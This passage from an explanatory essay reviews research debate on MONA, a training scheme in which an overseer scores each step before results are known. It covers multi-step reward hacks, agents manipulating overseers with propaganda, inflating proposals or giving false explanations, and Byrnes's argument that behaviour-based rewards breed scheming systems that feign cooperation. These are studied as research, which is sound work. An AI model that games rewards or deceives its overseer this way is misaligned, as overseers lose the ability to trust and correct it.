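Lindner conceded that the best policy under myopic training could include such a multi-step hack, but argued that training is much less likely to find it, because training changes a model gradually, according to what scores slightly better at the time. Ngo's example instead starts with a model that already makes long-term plans to outwit its overseer. Lindner's defence is about how agents learn, so it doesn't refute the claim that the best policies are equivalent.

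Filan tried to construct a case in which small improvements would be enough to lead to a hack, and admitted that it was unrealistic. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to make one that is mildly neurotoxic and pleasant. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs up, so they give a thumbs up now. A slightly stronger chemical scores slightly higher, and training can move toward stronger chemicals without the system planning anything. Lindner did not object to the logic, but he questioned how often a step that gains approval would also happen to set up a hack, and said that in this case the outcome reward was leaking into the approval.

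He later distinguished foreseeing manipulation from undergoing it. If a simulator showed the overseer that they would take the chemical and then approve of it, they would be more suspicious than if they gave a score after taking it. This partly answers the premise that predicted and actual results mislead people equally. It works for the chemical, because predicting that someone will be woozy doesn't make them woozy. It works less well for the novel if the overseer predicts the text itself, since reading predicted propaganda is much like reading actual propaganda.

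In the AXRP interview, Filan and Lindner also worked out that foresight is harmful in a "middle zone of knowledge", where the overseer foresees that a step will lead to high reward but doesn't realise that something is wrong with how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees both the reward and the problem disapproves. Lindner thought the middle zone would be rare, because someone good enough at forecasting to foresee the reward would usually see the problem too, but he accepted prediction markets as an exception.

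### Actions that only look good

In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked about the opposite failure. He imagined a computer-using agent trained on a trillion small actions, each scored by models that debate its merits without seeing its results. He expected the agent to learn actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing.

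Shah answered with the restaurant booking example. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu", but they should then approve of going back and clicking "Book", since they can see the history and are unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also recommended showing the overseer the page that each click leads to, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many simple errors. When Kokotajlo asked why companies weren't already training agents this way if it worked, Shah declined to speculate, though he doubted that any AI company is so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. He added that he expects MONA to often lower observed reward and that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably wouldn't want to use it yet.

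Shah's answer about the booking agent is convincing for tasks where mistakes are visible and easy to undo, such as a wrong click that sets the agent back two steps. When building the rocket, however, the overseer may have no later opportunity to notice a wrong bolt, which may destroy the rocket.

Another commenter suggested having models debate which of two reasoning steps is better until a human rater is convinced. The rater would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several small steps to the same conclusion. The commenter conceded that the rater might become too confused to be useful over a long enough chain of reasoning. But an agent should find it easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step.

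There is some evidence that approval can be useful in this sense. When a reader asked whether a MONA agent would do better than an overseer choosing the actions, one of MONA's co-authors replied that true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so the agents improved on the model they started from. That model is only a rough stand-in for the overseer. In the coding task, for example, the researchers had told the agent, but not the rater, to be a bad programmer. Some of the feedback also came from running the code and from the loan labels rather than from anyone's judgement.

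### Byrnes on the cost of safe approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts the usefulness of approval more than its safety. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he examined a version he had heard from the AI safety writer Holden Karnofsky and later identified with MONA, in which an AI system thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes scores the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training applies that score only to the thinking since the previous step.

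Byrnes agreed that this solves one problem. Under ordinary RL, an agent might gain a little influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and learn to seek more influence. An agent trained only on isolated thinking gets no such reinforcement. But it does learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and its explanations may become disinformation where the auditor can't check them. Karnofsky's view was that this isn't the kind of habit that leads to catastrophe, and Byrnes found that plausible.

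Byrnes's main objection was that the agent might be unable to accomplish anything significant. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be a good idea, but the auditor can't tell without understanding much of the design so far. The agent is optimizing only for how its next proposal will look, not for the success of the aeroplane. Byrnes argued that the project can therefore advance only if the auditor can pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones.

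To see roughly how demanding this is, suppose the auditor's scores differ from the true values by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The most overrated of 1,000 useless proposals will score about $3.2\sigma$ too high on average, and the most overrated of a million about $4.9\sigma$. The useful proposal has to be better by roughly that much to get the highest score. With a thousand times as many candidates, the gap therefore has to be only about one and a half times as large. But an agent that has learned what impresses the auditor doesn't pick its proposals at random, and an auditor who lacks the context for the bolt question may see no difference between the proposals.

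Proposals to gather information are also hard to judge, because their value depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes imagines an agent that says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The agent will claim to be unsure whenever that earns a better score, so the auditor can reward purchases that look likely to resolve someone's uncertainty but can't tell whether they would resolve the agent's.

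In his rocket example, Ngo argues that an overseer who could judge the bolts would know enough to pass on a hack. Byrnes, in his aeroplane example, doubts that the overseer could judge the bolts in the first place. Lindner is more optimistic because he finds research proposals far easier to evaluate than to write, and often reads good ones from students that he wouldn't have thought of. But those students want their projects to succeed and have no reason to hide what they know.

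Developers can also make the auditor's job easier by choosing larger steps. In Lindner's example, an agent works for an hour instead of a day, and the overseer then judges whether its approach is good. He recommends the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. A longer step gives the overseer more information but also gives the agent more opportunity to hack within that step.

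Byrnes returned to MONA in July 2025 in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI system's visible behavior or on the state of the world. He argues that such rewards eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to misbehave, because to the system a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. He rejects MONA as a solution mainly for the capability reasons he had given before, though it might appear to avoid the problem because power gained later doesn't help with the current step. He also worries that a MONA agent could come to care about the long term by accident. Its expectations about the future partly match the overseer's, so they correlate with approval, and training may reinforce desires based on them.

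Shah replied that this worry would justify saying only that such a thing might happen, not that it surely will. Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote. Shah also argued that AI assistants that help with oversight don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that developers could use each trustworthy generation to oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this counterargument and revised his passage, though he still doubted the approach for other reasons.

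### How much foresight a hack needs

Ngo's conclusion depends on the claim that any overseer with enough foresight to reward a good but unfamiliar plan also has enough to reward a hack. A small example with invented numbers shows when this claim is true.

Suppose the overseer always scores a conventional opening to a novel at 0.8. An experimental opening, which would lead to a better book, gets 1.0 if the overseer foresees where it leads and 0.7 if they don't. A third opening, which sets up propaganda later, also gets 0.7 if the overseer doesn't foresee where it leads. If they do foresee it, they give the opening 1.0 if the propaganda sways them and 0.2 if they recognise it as propaganda.

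Let $f$ be the probability that the overseer foresees where an opening leads, and $d$ the probability that they recognise propaganda they have foreseen. The average scores are

$$\text{experimental} = 0.7 + 0.3f, \qquad \text{propaganda} = 0.7 + f\,(0.3 - 0.8d)$$

The experimental opening beats the conventional one when $f$ is above one third. The foresight at which propaganda does so depends on $d$:

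| Chance of recognising foreseen propaganda ($d$) | Foresight needed to teach the experimental opening | Foresight at which propaganda beats the conventional opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 33% | above 33% |
| 10% | above 33% | above 45% |
| 20% | above 33% | above 71% |
| 25% or more | above 33% | never |

If the overseer never recognises propaganda, the two thresholds are the same and Ngo is right. If the overseer sometimes recognises it, there is a range in which approval is both useful and safe. With $d$ at 10% and $f$ at 40%, the experimental opening scores 0.82 and the propaganda 0.79. The agent therefore learns to use the experimental opening where one is available, and otherwise keeps to the conventional one.

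Ngo's reply about equal ability to notice doesn't remove this range. Suppose reviewers of the finished book also recognise propaganda 10% of the time and are otherwise swayed by it. They give it an average score of 0.92, as in the prediction-market example, so outcome-based RL would prefer the propaganda to the conventional opening. But the range is narrow when $d$ is small, and a developer wouldn't know $f$ and $d$.

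The example also assumes that overseers foresee good plans and hacks equally well. Ngo's comparison between engineering and persuasion suggests that hacks may be easier to foresee, which would shrink the safe range or remove it. However, predicting how bolts behave and predicting the effects of propaganda are different skills, and engineers can calculate whether a bolt will hold without predicting what the agent will later write. An agent can also gain approval for a good plan by explaining it honestly, which it could not do for a hack. This advantage disappears if the agent can give a false explanation that the overseer cannot check.

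Which answer is more plausible therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Foresight that makes the agent useful | Foresight that would pass on a hack | Is it the same foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table | Which page leads to the booking form | That a bug will later log a huge reward | No |
| Choosing rocket parts | Which loads each part must bear | How later reports will sway the reviewers | Mostly not |
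| Writing a bestseller | How readers will react to later chapters | How readers will react to later chapters | Nearly |
| Setting up a company to meet a profit target | That the company will meet its target | That the company will meet its target | Yes, unless the overseer can also see how |

Ngo's argument is strongest where the agent succeeds by influencing people or by handing the work to something whose methods the overseer can't follow, and weakest where the overseer can check the reasons for success separately from the score.

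Filan proposed an experiment to test how useful limited foresight can be. Researchers would train a Go program myopically, using the value function of a 5-dan amateur as approval, and see how far the program surpassed that player. He noted that some AI-discovered openings look bad to people at first but make sense when they look about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Lindner thought that with a good enough approval signal the program might become significantly superhuman, though it would miss some exceptional moves. Since Go has no reward hacks, the experiment could measure how much capability an agent gains from such an overseer, but not whether that overseer would reject a hack.
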